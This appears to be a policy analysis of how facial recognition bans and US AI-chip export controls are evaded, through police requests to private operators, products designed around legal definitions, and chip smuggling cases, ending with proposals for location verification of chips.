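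*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, also found that an officer had asked for pre-robbery footage of a suspect who was already in custody. Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers who had sent photographs, but the department dismissed the complaints on the grounds that a request was not a "use" of facial recognition.

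That distinction does not fit the department's policy, which requires officers to make all requests for access to facial recognition through the intelligence unit. An officer who emails Lagarde directly has skipped that step, whether or not the email counts as use. The policy's separate rule against contacting outside bodies without approval does have a gap, because it lists other jurisdictions, the state and federal agencies, but not private groups.

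In one of the November emails, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". This probably refers to the department's remote access to Project NOLA's cameras rather than the live facial recognition alerts. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that Project NOLA cut off that access in September because the police had given homicide footage to a television company. It restored the access after Lagarde met Kirkpatrick on 4 November, the day before the email, but left the alerts off.

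In December 2025, Lagarde told NPR that Project NOLA still ran searches for state and federal police. It also tracked whom the city's police were looking for and sent the department what he called "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted one of those people. This resembles the bulletins that San Francisco's police sent to the Bay Area's fusion centre. The department does not have to request a search if it knows that Lagarde already watches for the people it wants. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game" and worried that surveillance by people with no official role would get around the legal limits on the police.

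As of late 2026, the council had passed no ordinance on the subject since the one in 2022. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that a bill to widen police use had been withdrawn. The network was still running in August 2026, when Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* reported that the network's website offered automatic alarms for "a known shoplifter or blacklisted person". It is less clear whether officers still ask Lagarde for searches. Wollenweber told Stanley that he had received no police records from after November 2025.

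The New Orleans Police Department has also drafted a new policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, and invited public comment on it. The draft would require officers to log every request to "any outside entity", which would include a nonprofit. But it would also drop the rule against using facial recognition as a surveillance tool and let officers use the technology to locate people in several circumstances, including when there is a warrant for their arrest. Private searches would be easier to trace, but many of them would be allowed.

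### Vendors, free licences and sharing rules

New Orleans provides strong evidence that police ask private operators to run searches for them. A police report and Project NOLA's own account document the stolen phone case, and internal emails document the later requests. But Project NOLA is an unusual operator, a local nonprofit whose founder used to work for the department, so this one case doesn't show that detectives commonly send photographs to the staff of commercial software companies. Such a company would be technically able to run the same searches, however, and a search by its staff might leave no trace in the department's records except an email.

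Vendors can also give the police direct access without a normal purchase. In 2025, Biometrica offered Milwaukee's police free search licences in return for about 2.5 million booking photographs. Milwaukee had no ban to get around, but the offer shows how a department could acquire facial recognition without asking its council for money. Councils often learn about new police technology from a budget request or a contract, and an exchange of data may involve neither. Councils may also not hear about free trials, which a single officer may be able to accept.

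San Francisco's ordinance would cover both, because it forbids departments to "obtain" the technology and does not mention payment. A city that relies only on its control of spending would miss them. The exchange also harms the people in the photographs in a way that no budget shows. Police take booking photographs at arrest, so some of these people were never convicted.

A vendor could in principle enforce a ban on its customers' behalf, but doing so is difficult. Clearview AI's rule against sharing access did not stop the searches for Austin. The company can see that a customer in Leander has run a search, but it can't easily tell that the photograph came from an Austin detective or that the result went back to one.

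Lagarde's safeguard has a similar weakness. He says he asks for a case number with every facial recognition request, to confirm the investigation is real. This may stop an officer from looking up an ex-partner, but a detective breaking the city's rules will usually have one too. To enforce a local ban, an operator would have to ask which agency the case belonged to and whether that agency was allowed to make the request. It would then have to turn away some of the people it most wants to help or sell to.

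### Extending the ban to businesses

Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to shops, restaurants and other businesses open to the public. A shop that doesn't run the search has no match to pass to the police, so nobody has to work out whether the police asked for one.

The city code makes a few exceptions. A business may use facial recognition where necessary to comply with another law. People may unlock their own phones and computers with their faces, and social media apps may detect faces automatically. The code also includes a private right of action, so someone injured by a violation can sue the business for their losses or $1,000 per day of violation, whichever is greater.

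A rule like Portland's would have made it much harder to build Project NOLA's network, which depends on bars and shops that agree to host cameras. But it might not have ended the network, because Portland's ban does not extend to private homes, and a camera on a house can watch a public street as well as one on a bar. Agaro notes that some of Project NOLA's facial recognition cameras are at residential locations.

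Banning private use also stops businesses from using facial recognition for purposes that have nothing to do with the police. A shop in Portland may not use it to spot a person who has robbed the shop before, even if the shop never shares the result. Tim Blake, who hosts a Project NOLA camera above the door of his French Quarter bar, says he and his staff feel safer with it. Owners like him have a reason to oppose a ban or ask for an exemption, and every exemption leaves the police a possible source of results. Syracuse exempts financial institutions, for example, so a bank investigator there could still identify a suspect and send the name to a detective.

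A city could instead let businesses keep using facial recognition and forbid its police to sign up for alerts or request searches from anyone, public or private. That would cover the app in New Orleans and the emails to Lagarde, but not the tips he describes as unsolicited, unless the city also barred the police from acting on them. An officer would then have to ignore a call giving the location of someone wanted for murder, which few councils would accept.

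Portland's approach avoids that choice, but it depends on people finding out that a business has scanned them. NPR found that most passers-by on Bourbon Street seemed unaware that many of the cameras there could recognise faces, even though the cameras are in plain sight. Customers who don't know they were scanned can't sue for the $1,000 a day on offer.

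## Products designed to fall outside the definition

Reclassification means removing the feature that a legal definition names, or reducing it to just below a legal limit, while keeping as much of the product's usefulness as possible. For example, instead of asking a neighbouring force or a nonprofit to run a facial recognition search, police can buy software that does a similar job without analysing faces. The chipmaker Nvidia modified chips this way for its Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports of its best AI chips. Because reclassification is a form of lawful avoidance, only a new definition can stop it.

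### Tracking people by their clothes and build

Veritone, an American company, sells a program called Track that searches recorded video for people by their body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. By May 2025 Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). Federal prosecutors had started using it in August 2024. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the "whole vision behind Track" was to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces", and that it also works when a face is hidden.

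Suppose a shop's camera films a thief in a green parka who keeps his head down. An investigator loads the footage into Track with video from body cameras, drones and doorbells, and selects the thief. The software searches the other files for similar figures and arranges the likely matches in a timeline. One clip might show the man getting into a car with a readable number plate.

Facial recognition can identify a stranger, whereas Track only shows where else somebody who looks like him appears. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, said in StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn't need biometrics or license plates* that police looking for people "generally know who they are" and are just trying to find them. This doesn't quite fit Steelberg's remark about identifying criminals, but following a person through enough video can lead to a name even if the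 software doesn't supply it. In the New Orleans stolen phone case, a clothing search turned up better pictures of the suspect's face, and facial recognition then identified the suspect. A detective in a city with a ban could show such pictures to witnesses instead.

The ACLU told MIT Technology Review that it had not previously seen this kind of tracking system used at scale in the United States. Its lawyer Nathan Wessler said that if somebody wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, following them across many cameras is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". He also thought police would start searching video they previously had no interest in, because Track doesn't need a clear view of anyone's face. Gacek replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool.

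Gacek's description may be accurate for an investigator with a few hundred hours of footage from one riot, but it doesn't address Wessler's worry about what the police could do with much more. Wessler's comparison, however, is weaker over long periods. Police can follow someone by their coat for an afternoon, but two years later that person may have given it away, and many other people may own the same one. Track is therefore a close substitute for facial recognition when police want to follow a person, but a poor one when they have a single picture and want a name.

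Steelberg said in 2025 that Track was less than a year from working on live video. In July 2026, Intel's product brief *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026) still described it as a tool for recorded video. The brief includes a disclaimer that Track "does not perform automated identification".

Other companies offer similar tools. Flock, best known for cameras that read licence plates, lets police search footage by typing a description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some mentioned the person's race or signs of their political affiliation. (Veritone's Track uses skin tone to tell people apart, but the company says users can't search by it.) *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* (Bonk, 2026) reports that in August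 2026 Flock was testing a tool that identifies people by their driving habits.

MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police in any city with a facial recognition ban had adopted Track. Steelberg's remarks are good evidence that Veritone built Track with such restrictions in mind, but they don't show how often police have used it to get around them.

### Track under the Boston and Oakland bans

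Boston's ordinance defines face surveillance as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify a person, or to capture information about them, "based on the physical characteristics of an individual's face". This covers software that guesses a person's mood or age from their face as well as software that identifies them. But Track, as Veritone describes it, doesn't rely on faces, so Boston's ban would not stop the police from using it.

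Boston's council knew that such software existed. Shortly before the vote in June 2020, police representatives told a committee about BriefCam, a program for searching and summarising video. According to Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), they said they could switch off its facial recognition and keep its object recognition, which would save time and money, and they wanted to be sure the ordinance would allow this. The council then adopted a definition that covers only faces, but the report doesn't record whether the police's request influenced it.

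New Orleans banned BriefCam by name six months later. Its 2020 ordinance, The Lens reported, also prohibits "characteristic tracking" software, defined as any system that can track people or objects by colour, size, shape, clothing, accessories "or any other trait that can be used for tracking purposes". Track plainly falls under this definition. A camera that counts lorries on a bridge might too, if it follows each one by its shape and speed. The city's abandoned 2025 facial recognition bill would also have authorised police to use characteristic tracking, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

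Oakland's definition falls between the other two. It covers software that identifies someone by their face and software that "identifies or logs characteristics of an individual's face, head, or body" to infer their emotions, associations, expressions or location. Track logs a person's build and hair to work out where they have been, so a search that uses those traits seems to be banned. It is less clear whether the definition covers a search for only a green parka, because a parka is not a characteristic of the body.

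Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) widened the ban to "other remote biometric recognition", which includes recognising people from a distance by physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics. The council was trying to anticipate new products, and the ordinance mentions a US military laser that identifies people by their heartbeat from up to 200 metres away and Chinese police tests of software that recognises people by how they walk. But the amendment limits the ban to technology that "uses biometric information", a phrase it doesn't define. Veritone advertises Track as working "without using biometric data".

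Wessler says the meaning of "biometric" is far from settled. It usually refers to lasting features such as faces, fingerprints and gait. It doesn't include clothes, and body size is borderline. On the most natural reading, Oakland's ban covers a Track search by build or hair, but a police lawyer could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover a search by clothing alone.

As a fallback, the same chapter of Oakland's code requires the council to approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it, including software that analyses images of identifiable people. Even a version of Track that searched only for clothes would need a public hearing and a written policy on its use. This requirement covers products the council didn't predict, but it keeps them out only if the council is willing to refuse them.

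### How the chip limits work

The chip controls define restricted chips numerically, so we can check exactly how a product got around the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export chips that met both of two conditions. The first was that the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels this out. In the Bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

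The second condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting transfers to and from memory. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow links make a chip less useful for that work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the definition in October of that year. It dropped the condition about links and added one about density, as National Law Review explained. The two figures that now matter are:

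total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Under the 2023 limits, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. (For some chips in the lower bands, the exporter could use an exception after notifying the Bureau.)

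The Bureau added the density limit because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones, a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes. A chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the manufacturer splits the design in two, each half has a performance of only 2,400 but also half the area, so its density is still 6 and it still needs a licence. To get below the density limit, the manufacturer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

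### The A800 and the H20

The table applies both sets of limits to three Nvidia chips, using the company's published performance figures. Nvidia has not published the H20's area. The chip appears to be a cut-down version of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the controls began, so the table uses the H100's area.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second at 16 bits | 312 | 312 | 148 |
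| Total processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Main links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Area (square millimetres) | 826 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| Licence needed under the October 2022 limits? | Yes | No | No |
| Licence needed under the October 2023 limits? | Yes | Yes | No |

The A100 was only 4 percent over the 2022 limit on arithmetic, and its main links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau had presumably chosen its numbers with this chip in mind. Nvidia then made the A800, which did the same arithmetic but had its main links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. A slower conventional connection to the rest of the computer added about 64, for a total well under 600. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so the A800, which met only the one on arithmetic, fell outside it.

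Nvidia made a version of the H100 for China, the H800, with slower links between chips. Its total processing performance was almost 16,000, more than three times the performance limit, but it was still legal to export without a licence.

The effect of the slower links on Chinese buyers depended on how they used the chips. A single chip running a small model hardly uses its links, so an A800 would have been about as good as an A100. In a large training run, chips spend more time waiting for each other's results, but engineers can avoid some of this delay by having the chips calculate while they communicate. The slower links therefore handicapped buyers much less than a limit on arithmetic speed would have.

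The 2023 limits ended the workaround, because any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more now requires a licence, regardless of its links. Nvidia then released the H20, which scores 2,368 and has a density of 2.91. The density limit is 3.2 for chips that score between 1,600 and 2,400, so the H20 falls below it. At a score of 2,400 the limit drops to 1.6, so the H20 would have needed a licence if its score had been just over 1 percent higher.

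The H20's score was about 15 percent of the H100's. But the new rule no longer counted links, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast ones. The rule also did not count memory speed, and the H20's memory was larger and faster than the H100's. This made the H20 better at running AI models than its score suggests, because a large language model generating text often spends more time fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic. Arithmetic speed, which the definition did measure, matters most for training.

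These sales were lawful. Apart from separate restrictions on particular buyers, Nvidia could export the A800 to China without a licence until the new limits came in late in 2023, and the H20 until April 2025. That month, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory speed or its links. (It has since permitted sales of the H200, a chip far above all of these limits.)

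### The ban on city iPhones

San Francisco made the opposite mistake when the definition in its 2019 facial recognition ban accidentally covered city employees' iPhones. Staff discovered the problem after the ordinance passed, when they began listing the technology the city already owned. The phones were illegal even with face unlocking turned off, as Lee Hepner, an aide to the supervisor who led the campaign for the ban, confirmed to Wired (quoted in Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban*).

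In December 2019, the supervisors amended the ordinance to let departments have devices with built-in facial recognition if the devices were critically necessary and had no alternative. Employees still had to unlock their phones with a passcode, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones*. Techdirt accepted that the change might have been necessary but worried that officials could stretch the words "critically necessary" after a tragedy or a rise in crime.

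Other cities based their exceptions on what a device is for. Boston and Oakland both let employees unlock their devices with face recognition as long as they use the feature for nothing else. EFF sees some sense in this because city staff sometimes keep information about residents on their phones, and some might not lock them at all if they had to enter a passcode each time.

The breadth of San Francisco's ban also had a benefit. Neither the public nor the sponsoring supervisor's office knew that the police had a facial recognition system for searching booking photographs. The police began a 90-day trial of it in January 2019, just as the supervisors were proposing the ban, and dismantled its servers when the ban took effect that July. If the ordinance had covered only the use of facial recognition, the police could have kept the system and promised not to use it.

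Definitions that are too broad tend to get corrected because the people they inconvenience know about it and can complain. San Francisco fixed its mistake about seven months after passing the ordinance because the city's own staff needed their phones. Companies also objected to the 2022 chip rule, and one commenter warned that firms without specialist lawyers would "over-comply" by stopping lawful exports. The Bureau disagreed that the rule was too complex but simplified its calculations anyway. When a definition is too narrow, the people it fails to protect may never find out. Someone whom police follow across a city by tracking their coat is unlikely to know that Track exists, so they are unlikely to complain to the council.

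This is a reason for a city to start with a broad definition and add exceptions as problems appear. It risks adding too many, because the people asking for exceptions will usually be better organised than the people the ban protects.

### Precise rules and purpose-based standards

Legal theorists distinguish between rules, which set out in advance exactly what is forbidden, and standards, which state a purpose and leave someone to judge each case. A 30-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, and a law against dangerous driving is a standard. The 4,800 limit for chips is also a rule, as is a law that covers AI models above a set amount of training computation.

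With a precise rule, companies know what they can sell, and officials can check a chip with simple arithmetic. But engineers also know how far to slow down a product so that it falls outside the rule. The H20 scored 2,368, so Nvidia was very likely aiming to stay just under the 2,400 threshold.

A standard is harder to design around than a fixed limit. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, tried to attach an informal standard to the chip limits. She warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still let China do AI work, she would restrict it the next day. The H20 fitted that description, yet it stayed legal for more than a year after her warning. Such a threat works only if officials are ready to carry it out, which means restricting a chip that complies with the published limits and that a company has already paid to develop.

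The 2023 rule itself contains a standard. To spare gaming chips, it exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres if they score below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300, so it needed a licence for China. Nvidia then produced a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700. Its density is well above the limit, so it would need a licence if Nvidia sold it for data centres. It doesn't need one as a gaming card, although a buyer could still put several in a server. The Bureau evidently wasn't satisfied with this wording, because it asked the public how to define such chips more specifically.

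The Bureau also used a transistor count as a warning sign for factories that make chips to other companies' designs, which may not know whether an order is subject to the controls. Under the 2023 rule, if a company headquartered in China orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory has to treat the chip as probably needing a licence unless it can establish otherwise. A designer who stops at 49 billion transistors avoids the warning but gains little, because the performance limits still apply.

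The Bureau also considered regulating what a buyer can do with a group of chips. In 2023 it asked for technical proposals that would prevent chips from working together in very large numbers, and it offered to exempt the chips from the controls if this worked. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate quickly with each other but could exchange no more than one gigabyte per second with anything outside the group. Buyers could then train small and medium-sized models but not the largest. This would fit the purpose of the controls better than a limit on each chip's speed, but it works only if buyers can't tamper with the hardware.

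A standard is difficult to apply to police technology because the police usually judge their own compliance. The New Orleans police department decided that emailing a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. A ban on "software that serves the same purpose as facial recognition" would cover Track in principle, but a police chief could argue, as Gacek does, that Track's purpose is only to save time watching video. The ban would need someone outside the department, such as a court or a privacy commission, to judge that claim.

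In June 2026, Berkeley's police asked the city council to approve policies for viewing private cameras and for software that searches police records and camera data. Facial recognition remains forbidden in Berkeley. For other AI features, the department proposed limits defined "by intended use rather than by technical architecture", according to the City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026). A person would have to authorise every investigative action, and officers would have to corroborate any AI output before detaining or charging someone.

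A company can't avoid these limits by analyzing coats or driving habits instead of faces. But the limits also allow much that a ban would forbid, and New York's similar policy of treating matches only as leads did not prevent the arrest of Trevis Williams. The more promising part of Berkeley's plan would require any company bidding for the contract to list the actions its system can take without a person's approval, so the council would not have to rely only on what the police intend to do with the system.

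## Smuggling restricted AI chips

Nvidia sold the A800 and the H20 to China legally. But Chinese buyers have also illegally obtained Nvidia chips far above the limits set by the export controls. Typically, someone buys the chips lawfully, or appears to, and then passes them on to a buyer in China who has no licence. Export officials call this diversion, and it often goes through a third country.

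### How sellers lose track of the buyer

Nvidia usually doesn't sell its chips directly to the people who use them. A server maker such as Super Micro or Hewlett Packard Enterprise buys the chips and builds them into servers, often eight to a machine. A distributor may then sell those servers to a data centre company, which may rent computing time to an end user, such as a firm training an AI model. Nvidia knows which server maker bought the chips, and the server maker knows who ordered the servers, but after another sale or two, neither may know who has the chips.

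Until November 2026, American companies could ship advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. Sending them on to China required one, but the smuggler was the one responsible for applying. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. Another think tank, CNAS (2025), suggested that the Bureau require notice whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner.

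### The Florida front company

In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to send Nvidia chips to China. Despite its name, Janford never handled a property deal. The indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), alleges that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, who owned Janford, used it to buy chips that then went to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied the chips through his Alabama electronics company.

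According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes Raymond's company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. If the allegations are true, the last legitimate seller in the chain was part of the scheme, so it would have been useless to rely on that seller to check who Janford was.

The group allegedly completed two of its four planned exports, sending 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The A100s that got through were the oldest and weakest chips the group tried to send. Prosecutors say more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China paid for the scheme.

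In its announcement, the Justice Department didn't disclose what first led investigators to Janford. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described the accusations as allegations on 1 December 2026. It mentions guilty pleas and judgments among its five cases, but doesn't specify whether any were in this one.

### The $160 million network

The second case involved chips that smugglers bought inside the United States by posing as ordinary customers. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping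 papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Because the $160 million includes attempted exports, the value of the chips that arrived may have been much lower.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. The complaint against Gong alleges that buyers told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that didn't need a licence. Gong's workers allegedly received the chips at American warehouses and replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

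Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The authorities had therefore found at least one shipment before they arrested him, although the Justice Department doesn't say how. The authorities eventually seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

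This method gets around checks that focus on foreign buyers. A company selling chips to a customer in New York needs no export licence and may see no reason to ask where the chips will go next. In *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter therefore advises sellers to check the end user even when the customer is American.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at his sentencing, which was scheduled for February 2026. By March, Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China.

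The timing of the case was awkward for the government. Nicholas Ganjei, the local US attorney, said the difference between these chips and the weaker ones approved for export was like "the difference between shooting a bullet and throwing a bullet" (Covering Katy News, *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*). On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

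### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme without naming Super Micro or the buyer, which it calls Company-1.

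Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at Company-1, a business in Southeast Asia, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly forged records naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance staff.

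The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025, not a measured total of what reached China. The announcement gives a value for diverted servers only from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. The alleged amount for those few weeks alone is more than three times the total in the Hsu case.

The servers were gone before anyone came to inspect them, and the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were dummies. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time and staying with a buyer.

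Some of the dummies were reused in December, ahead of a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

The announcement doesn't say what first aroused suspicion. The manufacturer's audit or the government inspection may have, but both took place months after the $510 million of servers had left.

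Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and the court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. The claims against both are still allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

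Newer cases look similar. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. Prosecutors allege that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries, using false paperwork (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

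### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect it of helping to move some of them to China.

But the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, federal agents inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

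In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. If the Super Micro indictment is right, smugglers had just moved half a billion dollars' worth of servers containing restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department requested the Megaspeed records that same month. Huang may not have known about either, but his claim was a strong one given that Nvidia had few ways to find out where its chips went after a sale.

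Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports his testimony that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China. He attributed this to a complicated supply chain, saying, "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer." He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and had never knowingly diverted its technology.

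Both statements could be true. If Nvidia lawfully sells chips to a server maker and someone three sales later sends them to China, Nvidia may have done nothing illegal, depending on what it knew. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in her opening statement of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

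Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, many of which were still in boxes, as servers often are for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. He told the senators that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed didn't want it to see every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

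Nvidia's own checks may have worked, as this account suggests, but Nvidia stopped the sales only a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records, so it is hard to tell how much was due to the checks and how much to the government's interest. The Korea Times also reports that Teter's testimony the day before contradicted Huang's.

### Customer checks and inspections

The simplest countermeasure is to make sellers find out more about their customers. A seller can demand a certificate naming the end user, look up who owns the buyer, and ask whether the buyer's data centre has enough space and power for the order. A property company in Tampa that orders hundreds of AI chips, for example, should fail these checks.

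Customer checks work less well when someone at the seller wants the sale to go through. Super Micro had a compliance team, but a co-founder who sat on the company's board allegedly helped deceive the team. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, took the case as evidence that the industry can't police itself (*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026). Sellers also lose money when they turn customers away. US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks as well (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board.

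The government can also check buyers itself before a sale. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. That would cover the routes through Malaysia and Thailand that Janford allegedly used. It would do less to stop Gong's alleged method, because people who label chips as generic computer parts won't apply for a licence. Smugglers could also move to countries not on the list, or set up front companies in the United States.

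Inspections after delivery can catch buyers who lied in their paperwork, but the dummy servers show how they can fail. Sun and the other broker could prepare the warehouse because they knew the inspector was coming. An inspector who arrived unannounced, or who picked some servers at random and switched them on, would have had a much better chance of noticing the fakes. The Bureau would need a lot more staff to inspect warehouses across Asia this way.

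American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers can give investigators direct evidence of a smuggling route. But investigators have to suspect a shipment in advance, and a tracker in the packaging is no use once somebody repacks the servers in unmarked boxes.

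### Location verification

Location verification would let chips provide evidence of where they are. The leading method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another computer can't answer for it, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

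Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost twice that far, so the chip can't be in China.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method is therefore better for clearing honest owners than for proving that someone smuggled a chip. A smuggler can't remove the delay caused by distance, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Singapore unless somebody has extracted its key and put it in a computer there.

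*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that companies could probably add location checks cheaply through software alone. It also recommends a central register of chips, since knowing a chip's location is of little use unless someone knows where it is supposed to be.

The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University. It compares pings with physical inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other methods, and favours pings supplemented by a few physical inspections. Pings are cheaper than inspections and easier to extend as the number of chips grows. CSET thinks the system would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

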